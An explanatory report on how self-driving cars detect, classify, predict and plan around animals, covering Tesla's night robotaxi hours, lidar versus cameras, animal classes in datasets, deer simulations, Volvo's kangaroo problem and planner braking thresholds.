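Neither experiment included high-speed driving. Momoh and Ahmed used no vehicle and timed their networks on data-center chips, which took 8 to 25 milliseconds to process each image. Puppala and colleagues used a vehicle but drove it slowly and did not connect the system to the brakes. At highway speed, vibration and quick changes of view would blur the images, because the heat-sensitive elements in cheap thermal cameras take several milliseconds to respond.

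False positives would matter more as well. Puppala and colleagues report a rate below 2% in good conditions. If that means 2% of images, a system processing 21 images a second could raise a false alarm about every two and a half seconds. They cite work on an earlier night-vision system in European cars, which found that tracking an animal for long enough removes nearly all false positives. But at 65 mph, a car travels 15 m during half a second of tracking, which is half the range of their camera.

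### Tesla's night hours in Austin

Detecting animals at night became a commercial issue for Tesla in 2026. In early October, its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced on X that the company's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. He said the main problem Tesla was trying to solve was how to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*).

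Tesla's robotaxi service opened in June 2025 with hours from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to Popa (2026) in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*. Teslarati reported that Tesla extended the hours to 2 a.m. about two and a half months later. In August 2026 Tesla cut the closing time to 10 p.m. and gave no official reason, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (AI唱反调, 2026), a Chinese commentary. On September 4 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that the next part of its version 15 software would make 24-hour service possible in about a month. Musk's post came at about the time 24-hour service was due.

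Some journalists doubted the explanation. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, points out that the sun sets in Austin just after 7 p.m. at that time of year, so the streets are as dark at 10 as at 11. Tangermann (2026) repeats the point in *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*. This is a good objection to the exact closing time but a weaker one to the general claim, because a company worried about hitting cats in the dark could sensibly limit how many dark hours its cars drive and add hours one at a time.

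The 2 a.m. closing time in 2025 is harder to explain, since cats were no easier to see then. One possible explanation is that the cars carried safety monitors, employees who could intervene. Popa reports that by August 2026 the Austin cars were running without them. The timing fits this explanation, but Tesla has not confirmed a connection.

Musk had little commercial reason to invent this problem, since he has argued for years that cameras are enough and stopping the service at night costs Tesla money. AI唱反调 calculates that running 24 hours a day instead of 16 would raise the fleet's theoretical capacity by half. The weakness he described also follows from the formula for contrast. Tesla warns in its manual that dim or unlit roads limit what the cameras can capture, as IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026) notes. The US road safety agency is separately investigating 3.2 million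 Teslas over crashes in poor visibility with Full Self-Driving engaged, according to Potter.

Tesla has since lengthened the hours again. *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (Rockweew, 2026) reported on October 17 that the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi without a steering wheel, would run until midnight. Six days later, just before the city's Formula 1 race, Tesla moved the closing time to 1 a.m. (Rockweew, 2026, *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1*). That is the most recent closing time reported for Austin, and it is still an hour earlier than before the August cut. Tesla also opened a robotaxi service in San Antonio on November 9 (CultureMap San Antonio, 2026, *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio*).

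Tesla may have added three hours of service in three weeks because new software detects cats better, or because it wanted to carry race crowds and accepted more risk. To tell which, one would need the detection rate for cat-sized objects on unlit streets before and after the change.

### The argument over cameras and lidar

Lambert proposes lidar and radar as the solution to the kitten problem. Tesla has never sold a car with lidar, and Popa notes that the company dropped radar in 2021. Waymo's latest cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, and its fleet of roughly 4,000 operates 24 hours a day. Lidar can help because it fails under different conditions from a camera. A camera may miss a cat that matches the road's color, but lidar can still measure the cat's height directly.

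Tangermann's claim that these sensors could "certainly" pick up kittens of any shade is too strong. A lidar with rows 0.1° apart would hit a 12 cm tall kitten with three or four rows at 20 m and about one at 75 m. In a city that is probably enough to register an object, but the software must still decide whether it is an animal or a paper bag, which depends on the label set and the training data.

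Tesla's Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, partly because of its cost. That objection is much weaker now. Potter reports that the carmaker Rivian puts the price at a few hundred dollars per vehicle. Musk has since argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe because the software has to choose when two sensors disagree, a problem he calls "sensor contention".

How much this problem matters depends on how the software combines the sensors. Suppose that on a dark street the camera misses 40% of cats and the lidar 10%, and that the misses are independent. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the car misses only 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. If the software requires both sensors to detect the cat, the car misses 1 − (0.6 × 0.9), or 46%, which is worse than with the camera alone. However, under the first rule the car brakes for every false positive from either sensor, and under the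 second for almost none. Developers can instead train a network on data from all the sensors together, so that it learns to rely more on lidar in the dark.

In October 2026 Musk gave a different answer, writing that visible-light cameras work very well at night if AI handles "the photon count". He appears to mean feeding the network raw readings from the camera chip instead of finished pictures. This can help, because ordinary image processing smooths away faint differences that a network could use. Combining images also helps, because the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of their number. Nine images triple it, but at 30 images a second they take about 0.3 seconds to capture, during which a car at 30 mph travels 4 m.

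If the cat and the asphalt reflect the same amount of light, neither technique can create contrast between them, because counting photons more carefully gives the same number for both. Real cats rarely match the road that closely, so better processing may well reduce the problem considerably. Potter points out that Musk's sentence describes what the software could achieve, not how the Austin fleet performs now.

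Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argues that the safety of camera-only systems "flattens out way too early" as developers add miles and training data. Waymo has an interest in this claim, and its 24-hour service is no better as evidence about cats than Tesla's shorter one. Still, lidar has a physical advantage in the narrow case that Musk described, because low contrast in visible light does not affect it. Popa mentions a New Jersey bill that would require two kinds of sensor besides cameras. Neither Tesla nor Waymo is known to use thermal cameras, although a cat on a cool night is one of the easiest targets for them.

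### Close to and beneath a stopped car

Sensors that can detect a deer at 100 m may not cover the ground beside the car's wheels, so long-range detection does not prevent every collision with a small animal. In October 2025, a Waymo taxi pulling away from a stop killed KitKat, a San Francisco cat that was right next to the car.

The car's body creates this blind zone. Take a camera behind the windshield at height *H*, with the front edge of the hood a horizontal distance *x* ahead of it and at height *h*. The camera's lowest line of sight grazes the hood edge and continues down to the road. An animal of height *z* is completely hidden if it is closer to the front of the car than

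*y* = *x*·(*h* − *z*) / (*H* − *h*)

A camera mounted 1.4 m above the road and 1.8 m behind a hood edge 0.8 m high cannot see a cat 25 cm tall within about 1.65 m of the front of the car. A child 1 m tall would remain partly in view up to the bumper. A lidar on the roof has a similar blind zone on every side, because the roof and body block its steepest beams.

Manufacturers fill the gap with sensors lower on the body. Newer Tesla Model Ys have a camera in the front bumper that captures the area below the windshield camera's view, but dirt and spray cover it easily. Waymo places short-range lidars around the vehicle. Many ordinary cars have ultrasonic parking sensors, which detect objects within a few meters by sending out sound pulses and timing the echoes. They work in the dark, but soft fur absorbs much of the sound, and a cat lying down may be below the beam. Tesla removed these sensors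 from its cars in 2022, according to Popa, and now uses cameras instead.

None of these sensors gives a full view of the space beneath the car, where cats often shelter for warmth or when frightened. A low-mounted lidar may reach a little way under the bumper, but the wheels and underbody block the rest. Braking does not solve the problem, because the outward-facing sensors register nothing before a wheel reaches the cat. If the cat lies half a meter in front of a rear wheel and the car pulls away at 1.5 m/s², this takes about 0.8 seconds.

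The car therefore has to detect the cat before it moves. The usual method would be for the software to keep a record of a cat that walks under the bumper and hold the car still until the cat comes out. But trackers commonly delete an object soon after they stop detecting it, since most vanished objects have left the scene or were false positives. A developer would have to make an exception for small animals that disappear at the edge of the car, and decide how long a taxi carrying a passenger should wait for a cat that may have left on the far side.

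If a cat crawls under a parked car while the sensors are off, the car has no record of it. A camera or heat sensor under the floor could detect the cat, but it would get dirtier there than anywhere else on the vehicle.

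## What the software calls an animal and where it expects it to move

Perception software and prediction software both learn from recorded examples, and animals are rare in the recordings. Companies seldom publish the label sets they use in their vehicles, so the best evidence comes from data sets that they and university groups have released for research.

### Animal classes in public data sets

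nuScenes, which the driverless-car company Motional publishes, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Annotators drew a 3D box around every object in 23 classes, twice for each second of driving. The team chose some scenes because they contained rare classes such as animals, according to *nuScenes* (2019), but the class is still tiny. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that reproduces the publisher's own table, lists 787 boxes for animals and 208,240 for adult pedestrians, a ratio of 1 to 265. An animal that stays in view for a whole scene gets about 40 boxes, so the 787 boxes could represent as few as 20 animals.

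The official nuScenes score ignores animals. The supplement to the published paper, *nuScenes* (2020), explains that the team merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten. It marks animals as "void", along with wheelchairs, strollers and ambulances. Detecting the animals in the test scenes therefore doesn't raise a network's score, but labelling a dog as a pedestrian lowers it, because that box counts as a false positive.

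Argoverse 2, from the former driverless-car company Argo AI, has more classes. There are 30, and the score counts the 26 with at least 6,000 boxes (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, *Argoverse 2*, 2023). Argoverse's documentation lists the classes by frequency. "Dog" is 19th, so it counts toward the score. It covers the whole canine family, which would include coyotes. "Animal" is last, so it must have fewer than 6,000 boxes. At ten boxes a second, that is less than ten minutes of footage of a single animal.

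The documentation defines "animal" as any animal large enough to affect traffic that does not fit "the Cat, Dog, or Horse categories". The public list has no cat or horse category, so under a literal reading of this definition, cats and horses have no class. Argo AI's internal list was probably longer. Annotators labeled only objects within 5 m of the drivable area, so they would have skipped a deer standing farther back among the trees.

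*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) presents the Waymo Open Dataset. The dataset has 2.8 million 3D boxes for pedestrians but none for animals, because its only box classes are vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Waymo also offers segmentation labels, which assign a category to each pixel or laser return. The 28 camera categories include "Ground Animal" and "Bird", but none of the 23 lidar categories is an animal. The camera labels separate individual vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists but not individual animals, so two deer standing together are labeled as a single patch.

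KITTI, a German data set from 2012 that many later ones imitate, has no animal class. Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 25,000 street photographs from around the world, is the exception, with classes for birds and ground animals. It outlines each animal individually and includes both classes in its benchmark score. But a network cannot learn how animals move from still photographs.

The table covers the data sets with 3D boxes, using the class totals that Wilson and colleagues give.

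| Data set | Classes labeled | Classes scored | Animal classes | Counted in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 3 | 3 | None | – |
| nuScenes | 23 | 10 | Animal (787 boxes) | No |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 4 | 4 | None | – |
| Argoverse 2 | 30 | 26 | Dog; Animal (under 6,000 boxes) | Dog only |

Newer data sets have the same gap. *DrivIng* (2026) describes a data set with 12 classes, and "Animal" is one of the two with the fewest boxes. Its dusk recording contains no labeled animals, although deer are most active around dusk and dawn.

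Researchers who use nuScenes sometimes delete the animal class. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) did so because animals are uncommon in driving. *SalienDet* (2023) also deleted it, for a similar reason, which is odder because that paper is about detecting unknown objects. In one of its tests, cars and pedestrians are the known classes, and traffic cones, trailers and other objects are treated as unknown. Deleting animals removed one of the few kinds of unknown object that can run into the road.

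Networks often do badly on rare classes. In the nuScenes supplement, a lidar-based network had an average precision of 68% for cars and 60% for pedestrians but only 1% for bicycles, which have 15 times as many boxes as animals do. Scarcity was only part of the reason. The figure rose to 30% when the researchers counted only bicycles on roads and sidewalks, probably because many of the others were parked and partly hidden. Wilson and colleagues also found that their baseline network performed poorly on dogs, despite what they considered a significant amount of training data.

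Developers can show a network rare examples more often during training, as the best entrants in the 2019 nuScenes competition did. But with perhaps a few dozen animals to learn from, the network would mostly learn to recognize those individuals. A single animal class also has to cover everything from a cat to a moose, which differ from each other far more than any two bicycles do.

These public data sets don't show which labels a commercial system uses. Waymo's taxis may well use animal classes that are missing from its public data, and a company with a large fleet can collect far more examples than any of these data sets contain. The public data mainly affect academic research, where a method gets little or no credit for detecting animals better.

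### An animal without a class of its own

A detector without an animal class may miss a deer, mislabel it or keep it as an unknown object. The outcome depends partly on how the network converts its internal scores into a label. Many classifiers use the softmax function. If *z*ₖ is the score for class *k*, the probability of that class is

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities of the listed classes always add up to 1. Suppose a deer scores 2 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car. Softmax then gives "pedestrian" a probability of 67%. If the scores are −3, −4 and −5, meaning that the deer looks like none of the three, the result is still 67%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Unless the list includes "background" or "unknown", the network cannot reject every class.

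Other detectors score each class separately with the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). A score of −3 gives 5%, so the software discards the box. These detectors are less likely to call the deer a pedestrian but more likely to miss it.

Training can make a network more likely to miss animals. If deer appear unlabeled in the training images, each box the network draws around one counts as an error, and training adjusts the network to avoid drawing such boxes. The network learns to treat deer as background, like trees. Adding more recordings of unlabeled animals reinforces this.

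Nelson Law's *It's a Zoo Out There*, a law firm's blog post from 2022, collects cases of Teslas mislabeling or missing animals. In 2020, a Model 3 on Autopilot steered around a deer that it had apparently classified as a pedestrian. A Model 3 also labeled a stuffed kangaroo as a pedestrian. In an informal test by the car site CarWow, a Tesla failed to detect a stuffed toy the size of a Labrador and a taxidermy cat. These are anecdotes about old software, and a stuffed animal lacks the movement that might help a network recognize a real one. The deer case shows that a car can avoid an animal it has mislabeled. Being mistaken for a person may help an animal if the planner gives more weight to avoiding people.

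In April 2022, Elon Musk wrote that the car registers horses as something but "just doesn't know that they're horses yet". Such an unknown object has a position and a size, so the car can avoid it. But the software has no specific prediction of how it will move, and it cannot easily distinguish a crouching cat from a bag.

### Detecting objects without naming them

Developers can rely less on the label set by detecting anything that stands on the road or moves across it. In one method, software compares successive lidar scans, estimates how each point has moved, and groups neighboring points that move together. It can then detect a running deer as an object even if no annotator has ever labeled a deer.

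*Unsupervised 3D Perception with 2D Vision-Language Distillation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested a method of this kind on Waymo's data. The method counts an object as moving if its speed exceeds 1 m/s. A deer walking onto the road would usually exceed that speed, but a grazing deer or a stalking cat might not. The method also excludes eleven background categories, including "vegetation", "road" and "fence", using a model trained on images and text. Animals are not among these categories, so the method can keep them, although a deer half hidden by a bush might match "vegetation".

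The experiment cannot show how well the method detects animals, because the researchers scored it against Waymo's boxes, which cover vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Even if the method can detect a deer, doing so would not raise its score, as with nuScenes.

An occupancy grid represents the space around the car as small cells rather than as objects. The software estimates the probability that each cell contains something solid. In the classic version, each sensor reading multiplies the cell's odds of being occupied, *p*/(1 − *p*), by a factor that reflects how reliable the reading is. Suppose a cell starts at 50%, or odds of 1, and each laser return multiplies the odds by 7/3. One return raises the probability to 70% and three raise it to 93%. A pulse that passes through the cell lowers the probability.

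The grid needs no label for a moose, an overturned trailer or a fallen mattress, so it is most useful for large animals that were absent from the training data and less useful for small ones. If the cells are 40 cm wide, a cat fills one or two, and the software may remove such a small group as noise or as a patch of uneven road.

Fast animals are also difficult. A deer running at 13 m/s moves 1.3 m, or more than three cells, between scans of a lidar that turns ten times a second, so no cell contains the deer long enough for evidence to build up. Newer systems therefore use a neural network trained to estimate both the occupancy and the velocity of each cell from recent sensor data. But the network may do worse on shapes and movements that are rare in its training data.

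A grid also doesn't identify what occupies a cell. Two deer side by side look like one wide obstacle, and a fawn and a trash can may look the same until the fawn moves. Developers can run a classifier alongside the grid to supply the information needed to predict movement. If the classifier fails, the planner can still use the grid to avoid the obstacle.

### Missed animals and false positives

Lowering the detection threshold raises recall but also causes more false alarms. Because an animal is rarely directly in the car's path, each additional detection can come with many false alarms. Suppose a car meets an animal in its path every 100 hours, and the system detects 90% of them and raises one false alarm every 10 hours. In 1,000 hours, it raises 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones. If a lower threshold raises recall to 95% but doubles the false alarms, then over 2,000 hours the car detects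 one more animal and brakes unnecessarily 200 more times. Each false alarm could cause a rear-end collision if the car brakes hard.

Better data or a better network can raise recall and reduce false positives at once. A test driver leaked Tesla's 2022 release notes for version 10.13 of Full Self-Driving Beta. According to Nelson Law, Tesla wrote in them that it had improved recall for animals by 34% and reduced false positives by 8% by doubling its "auto-labeled training set". Lowering the detection threshold to raise recall would normally have increased false positives.

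The notes don't give the recall before or after the update, but recall cannot exceed 100%, so the 34% improvement limits how high the old recall could have been. It was at most 75% (1/1.34) if the improvement is relative, or 66% if it is in percentage points. The earlier version therefore missed at least a quarter of the animals in Tesla's test data. The new version may have missed very few of them or most of them. If the old recall was 30%, for example, a relative improvement of 34% would raise it only to 40%.

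The notes also omit which species the test covered, how far away the animals were and how many appeared at night. Detecting a cow in a field by day counts as much toward recall as detecting a deer in the headlights, unless Tesla weighted them differently.

In auto-labeling, software rather than people labels the recordings. The labeling software can be larger and slower than the software in the car, and it can use later images to label earlier ones. For instance, once a deer has walked into the open, the software can trace it back to when it was a few pixels among the trees. But if the labeling software misses an animal throughout, the car's network learns from the recording to ignore the animal, so doubling the training set helps only if the labels are good.

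The reinforcement learning behind Tesla's August 2026 update rewards the car's actions rather than its detections, which is closer to what matters on the road. It also makes progress harder to compare with 2022, because a car can avoid more animals without any change in recall.

### Motion models built for cars and people

Prediction software works well for cars partly because roads constrain them. Argoverse calls its maps "powerful priors" because vehicles tend to follow the lane and pedestrians tend to cross at crosswalks. Deer don't follow lanes or use crosswalks. A map of fences, woods and streams might help predict their paths, but driving maps rarely include these in useful detail.

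The label also affects where the software predicts the animal will move. Moving pedestrians in nuScenes average 1.3 m/s. If the software labels a deer as a pedestrian and uses a similar speed, it will predict that the deer moves 1.3 m in the next second, but a deer fleeing at 13 m/s would move 13 m. If the software labels the deer as a vehicle, the predicted speed is more realistic, but vehicles cannot turn as sharply as deer.

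The public data for training prediction models don't fill this gap. Argoverse 2 includes 250,000 scenarios, in which a model receives five seconds of movement and must predict the next six. Wilson and colleagues name pets among the relevant road users, but the five types of moving object in the data are vehicles, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. In one baseline test, the researchers predicted each path by looking up similar recorded ones, with six guesses allowed. The best guess for a pedestrian ended 1.3 m from the true position on average, compared with 5.9 m for a vehicle. They attribute the difference to speed and warn that it doesn't mean pedestrian prediction is solved. A deer can run at a vehicle's speed and turn as freely as a pedestrian, so similar methods would probably do worse on it.

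Straight-line prediction needs no such data, but if the animal accelerates sideways at *a*, the result is wrong by

*e* = *a·t*²/2

after *t* seconds. For *a* = 5 m/s², the error is 0.6 m after half a second, 2.5 m after one second and 10 m after two, which is wider than a two-lane road. The method is good enough for a last-moment correction. But a car at 65 mph needs more than four seconds to stop, so it has to start braking when a straight-line prediction says little about where the deer will be.

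Better models would require measurements of how animals react to vehicles, and such measurements are scarce. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*, reviewed 45 publications on animals and automated machines, excluding purely technical work on detection. Only nine studied the interactions directly, and most of the examples they give involve drones, delivery robots or robotic lawn mowers. Tran and colleagues also note that animals that rely on hearing may find quiet electric vehicles harder to notice. Models based on reactions to noisier cars might therefore need correction.

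### The Lafayette College deer simulations

Font and Brown's search for the deer movements that are hardest to avoid grew out of earlier work at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania. Alexander Brown, who leads the work, said in the college's *Project Catches Deer in the Headlights of Autonomous Vehicles* that a robot avoiding something needs "some inkling of where it's going", which is hard to get with a deer. His students first built a simulator in which a person wearing a headset sat in a moving chair and reacted to virtual deer. The aim was to breed virtual deer that people would almost always hit, as a standard for automated cars to beat.

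Font and Brown later replaced the person with software. Their simulated deer moves in three phases. It first accelerates toward the road from a hidden or open position, with a speed of

*v*(*t*) = *v*ₘₐₓ·(1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*))

where *v*ₘₐₓ is its top speed and *τ* is the time it takes to reach 63% of that speed from a standstill. When the car comes within a certain distance, the deer slows and turns. It then accelerates again in the new direction. The program draws that direction from a normal distribution with a mean of 136° from the line between deer and car and a standard deviation of 28.3°. These values come from black-tailed deer that people had approached on foot, because suitable data on deer and cars did not exist.

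Each deer has five parameters: its initial heading, its distance from the lane (4 to 30 m), its top speed (5 to 18 m/s), *τ* (0.75 to 5 seconds), and the distance at which it reacts to the car (20 to 120 m). Each parameter can take 32 values, which gives about 34 million combinations, too many to test one by one. Font and Brown therefore used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 15 random deer, runs each against the car eight times, and scores each by how close it comes to the car. It then combines and alters the parameters of the deer that came closest to produce the next generation. The main experiment ran for 100 generations at each speed.

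The car had one of two controllers, one that could only brake and one that could also steer. The steering controller assumed that the deer would hold its speed and direction. When the deer did, this controller avoided a collision in 98% of the speed and angle combinations tested. It failed mainly when the deer ran straight toward the car at or near top speed. Deer that turned were much harder to avoid.

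Vegetation lowered the safe speed, which was about 19 m/s on open ground. With dense woods 4 m from the center of the lane, even 13 m/s (29 mph) could be too fast for the worst-case deer. In a second experiment, the road passed a wooded patch 80 m long, and the program searched for a safe speed at each point along the road. The car had to slow well before the patch, and it had to slow more when the trees were closer to the road. A manufacturer could run this search in advance and store the speeds in the car's map.

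The exact speeds are less reliable than the pattern. The second experiment ran at most 20 generations per speed, and repeated runs gave somewhat different results. Both experiments also assumed that the sensors detect every visible deer within 60 m, so the results are too optimistic for a camera at night. On the other hand, the simulated deer may be too agile. A top speed of 18 m/s with a *τ* of 0.75 seconds implies an average acceleration of about 15 m/s², or 1.5 times gravity, during the first 0.75 seconds. Few cars can brake that hard, and a deer on asphalt probably can't accelerate that fast. If the search settled on such deer, the recommended speeds are lower than they need to be.

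### Animals that react to the car

Font and Brown's deer reacts to the car only by turning. A real animal may also stop at the edge of the road, freeze in the lane or turn back, depending on what the car does. Makovetskyi and Thomsen included these reactions in a 2026 simulation of roadside radars that warn drivers about animals. Their Markov model has six states: foraging, approaching, hesitating, crossing, frozen and fleeing. The chance of moving to another state depends on the animal's present state and nearby traffic, but not on its earlier states.

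An animal forages for 2 to 10 seconds, approaches the road at 1.5 m/s and hesitates for 0.5 to 3 seconds. If no vehicle poses a threat, it has an 80% chance of crossing, at 4 m/s. If one does, it has a 10% chance of freezing and a 20% chance of fleeing, at 6 m/s. An animal that is already crossing has a 15% chance of freezing each time it perceives a vehicle braking hard.

In the simulation, warnings cut drivers' speed from 100 to 30 km/h. Slower cars frightened fewer animals away, so the share that entered the road rose from 39% to about 69%. With the full system, the collision rate per entry fell from 10.5% to 5.5%. Many more animals got across safely, but because more entered the road, total collisions fell only slightly, from about 2.4 to 2.2 per four-hour trial.

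Under this model, an automated car's choice of maneuver can change the animal's predicted path. Slowing early may encourage a hesitating deer to cross, while braking hard later may make it freeze in the lane. A program that predicts the deer's path first and then plans around it cannot represent this effect. It would have to predict a separate set of paths for each maneuver it considers, with a probability for each path.

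The numbers are not ready for such use. Makovetskyi and Thomsen did not test the system on a road, and their model gives a fox and a moose the same speeds and the same chance of freezing. Thomsen also runs the company that makes the sensors. The model's animals flee at 6 m/s, near the bottom of Font and Brown's range of 5 to 18 m/s, which shows that the available data constrain even speed only loosely.

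### Volvo and the kangaroos

A model that suits one species can fail on another for reasons its developers did not foresee. Volvo designed its large-animal detection in Sweden for moose, reindeer and cows, which are big and fairly slow. Drivers in Australia have about 20,000 collisions with kangaroos a year. In 2015 Volvo sent a team to film kangaroos near Canberra because they are smaller and move more erratically than the animals its system was designed for. After 18 months of study, Volvo still had no reliable way to detect them, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*. David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, said a kangaroo in mid-hop "looks like it's further away" and then seems closer when it lands.

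This is what one would expect if the software judged distance from the point where an object meets the ground. The lower that point appears in the image, the closer the object must be. The method works for a moose, which usually has at least one foot on the road. If the camera is at height *H* and the animal's feet are at height *h* above the road, an animal at distance *d* appears to be at

*d*′ = *d·H* / (*H* − *h*)

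If a camera is 1.4 m above the road and a kangaroo 40 m away has its feet 0.5 m off the ground, software that assumes the feet are on the road will calculate a distance of 62 m. A car that needs 50 m to stop would seem to have 12 m to spare when it is already 10 m too close. If the kangaroo takes a quarter of a second to reach that height, it would also seem to retreat at almost 90 m/s and then rush back. Tracking software may reject the sudden change in distance as an error and lose the animal, or average over several hops and place it too far away.

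A hop does not affect the distances that radar and lidar measure. Volvo's system used radar as well as a camera. The radar may not have corrected the error because a kangaroo reflects radio waves weakly, or because the software relied on the camera to confirm what the radar detected. Developers could also train a network on hopping kangaroos so that it judges distance from several cues, including the animal's apparent size.

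Volvo's problem with detecting kangaroos became widely known in 2017. In 2022, the firm Nelson Law still called kangaroos the biggest obstacle for Volvo's large-animal detection, but may only have been repeating the earlier reports.

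## How planning software weighs a possible collision with an animal

The planner receives a deer from the perception and prediction software as a box, a label and a few possible paths. It then has a fraction of a second to choose the car's path and speed. Developers set the rules and numbers that determine how much the planner does to avoid the deer. Companies rarely publish theirs, but the arithmetic is simple, and open-source planners contain examples.

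### Candidate paths and hard constraints

Many planners first generate a set of candidate paths. A common method takes several sideways positions the car could reach, several speeds and several durations, and draws a smooth curve from the car's present position to each combination. Seven positions, nine speeds and four durations give 252 candidates. Other planners, such as the one in Font and Brown's deer simulations, start with one path and adjust it until its score stops improving.

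In 2010 the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton suggested in 4brad's *Robocars vs. Deer and the flying bumper* that a car could dim its headlights so that a deer doesn't freeze, or make a loud noise to scare it away. A planner that compares only paths and speeds can't choose either action, no matter how much weight it gives to the deer.

The planner discards every candidate that breaks a hard constraint, a condition that no advantage can outweigh. For example, the car must stay on the road and its tires must have enough grip for the maneuver. Some planners also make avoiding obstacles a hard constraint. Font and Brown require every path to stay at least 2 m from the deer's predicted position, so their cost function doesn't include the deer. Their car also brakes hard as soon as it detects the deer, without first estimating the chance of a collision.

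A hard constraint against collisions works in a simulation where every detection is real. On a road, a detection may be false, and an animal's predicted position becomes less certain with each second. A planner that rejected every path with any chance of hitting anything would have no paths left. Hard constraints also can't rank paths when every path breaks them. If a deer jumps out 10 m ahead, the planner needs a way to select a path that hits it at 10 mph over one that hits it at 30. Developers therefore often limit hard constraints to confident detections at close range and use costs for the rest.

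### The cost function

Font and Brown score each path by adding up four terms over the steps of a one-second plan:

*J* = Σ (10·*y*² + *s*² + *v*² + 0.005·*a*²)

Here *y* is the car's distance from the center of its lane, *s* the change in steering angle since the previous step, *v* the sideways speed and *a* the sideways acceleration. The weights were chosen heuristically to perform well against obstacles that hold their speed and direction.

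The size of a weight means little without its units. In this formula, being 1 m off center adds a penalty of 10. Sideways acceleration would have to reach 45 m/s², more than four times gravity, to add the same penalty, and no ordinary car can corner that hard. The controller therefore gives almost no weight to how hard the passengers are thrown sideways, which is reasonable in an emergency but would be uncomfortable in everyday driving.

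A planner for everyday driving needs terms for collisions, comfort, progress and traffic rules. In a simple form,

*J* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ·*C*ᵢ + *w*₁·*D* + *w*₂·*T* + *w*₃·*R*

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the path hits object *i*, and *C*ᵢ is the cost of hitting an object of that class. *D* measures discomfort, such as the strength of braking, *T* is the time lost, and *R* measures rule-breaking, such as the distance driven across a solid line. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ convert these into the same units as the collision costs.

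The table applies this to a small figure at the edge of the road. All the numbers are invented. The penalty is 5 for hitting a dog and 1,000 for hitting a child.

| Path | Chance of hitting | Comfort, delay and rules | Total for a dog | Total for a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 30% | 0 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Brake gently | 10% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 100.2 |
| Brake hard | 1% | 1 | 1.05 | 11 |
| Steer across a solid line | 2% | 2 | 2.1 | 22 |

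The planner brakes hard for the child but gently for the dog, which leaves a 10% chance of hitting the dog. It would also brake hard for the dog if the penalty for hitting a dog were more than about 9.

Some researchers rank the considerations instead of adding them up. Engineers at the driverless-car company nuTonomy, later part of Motional, proposed such rankings, called "rulebooks", in 2019. If harm to people ranks above harm to animals, the planner compares paths by their risk to people and uses the risk to a dog only to break ties. Under a strict ranking, a one-in-a-million risk of injuring a passenger would outweigh the certain death of the dog. Developers can avoid this by treating small differences in risk as ties, but deciding how small a difference counts as a tie is much the same as choosing a weight.

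### The braking threshold

Suppose the car will hit an object with probability *p* if it carries on, and braking hard would certainly prevent the collision. Carrying on has an expected cost of *p·C*, where *C* is the cost of hitting the object. Braking hard costs *B*. Braking is the cheaper choice when *p·C* > *B*, or

*p* > *B*/*C*

The ratio *B*/*C* is the braking threshold. The next table again uses invented penalties, with hard braking set at 1. It shows when the vehicle would brake at each threshold if the estimated chance of a collision rose tenfold every second and reached 100% one second before impact.

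| Object | Cost of hitting it | Braking threshold | Braking begins before impact | Distance left at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.0 s | 54 m |
| Deer | 50 | 2% | 2.7 s | 36 m |
| Cat | 2 | 50% | 1.3 s | 17 m |
| Squirrel | 0.5 | None | Never | – |

The squirrel's threshold would be 200%, which no probability can reach, so the car never brakes hard for an animal if its software assigns a weight below 1 to hitting it. The car needs about 20 m to stop from 30 mph, including a half-second delay. It would stop for the person and the deer but hit the cat at about 12 mph, even if it had detected all three at the same distance. An observer can therefore mistake a low weight for late detection.

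If braking prevents only a fraction *e* of the expected harm, the threshold becomes *B*/(*e·C*). With *e* at one half, the deer's threshold rises to 4% and the cat's to 100%, so the planner would in practice never brake hard for the cat. When an animal appears late, the car has less room to stop, which lowers *e* and makes the planner less likely to brake hard.

If gentle braking has a penalty of 0.1 and would be enough to avoid the animal, the car slows for the cat at a 5% chance of collision and for the squirrel at 20%. A planner that never brakes hard for squirrels may therefore still slow down for them if it detects them early.

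The cost of braking also depends on the traffic, because it includes the risk that a passenger falls or that the vehicle behind hits the car. At these invented costs, a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously hurting a person has a cost of 1. If a truck is following closely and hard braking has a cost of 10, the threshold becomes 1% for a person and 20% for a deer, and the car no longer brakes hard for a cat.

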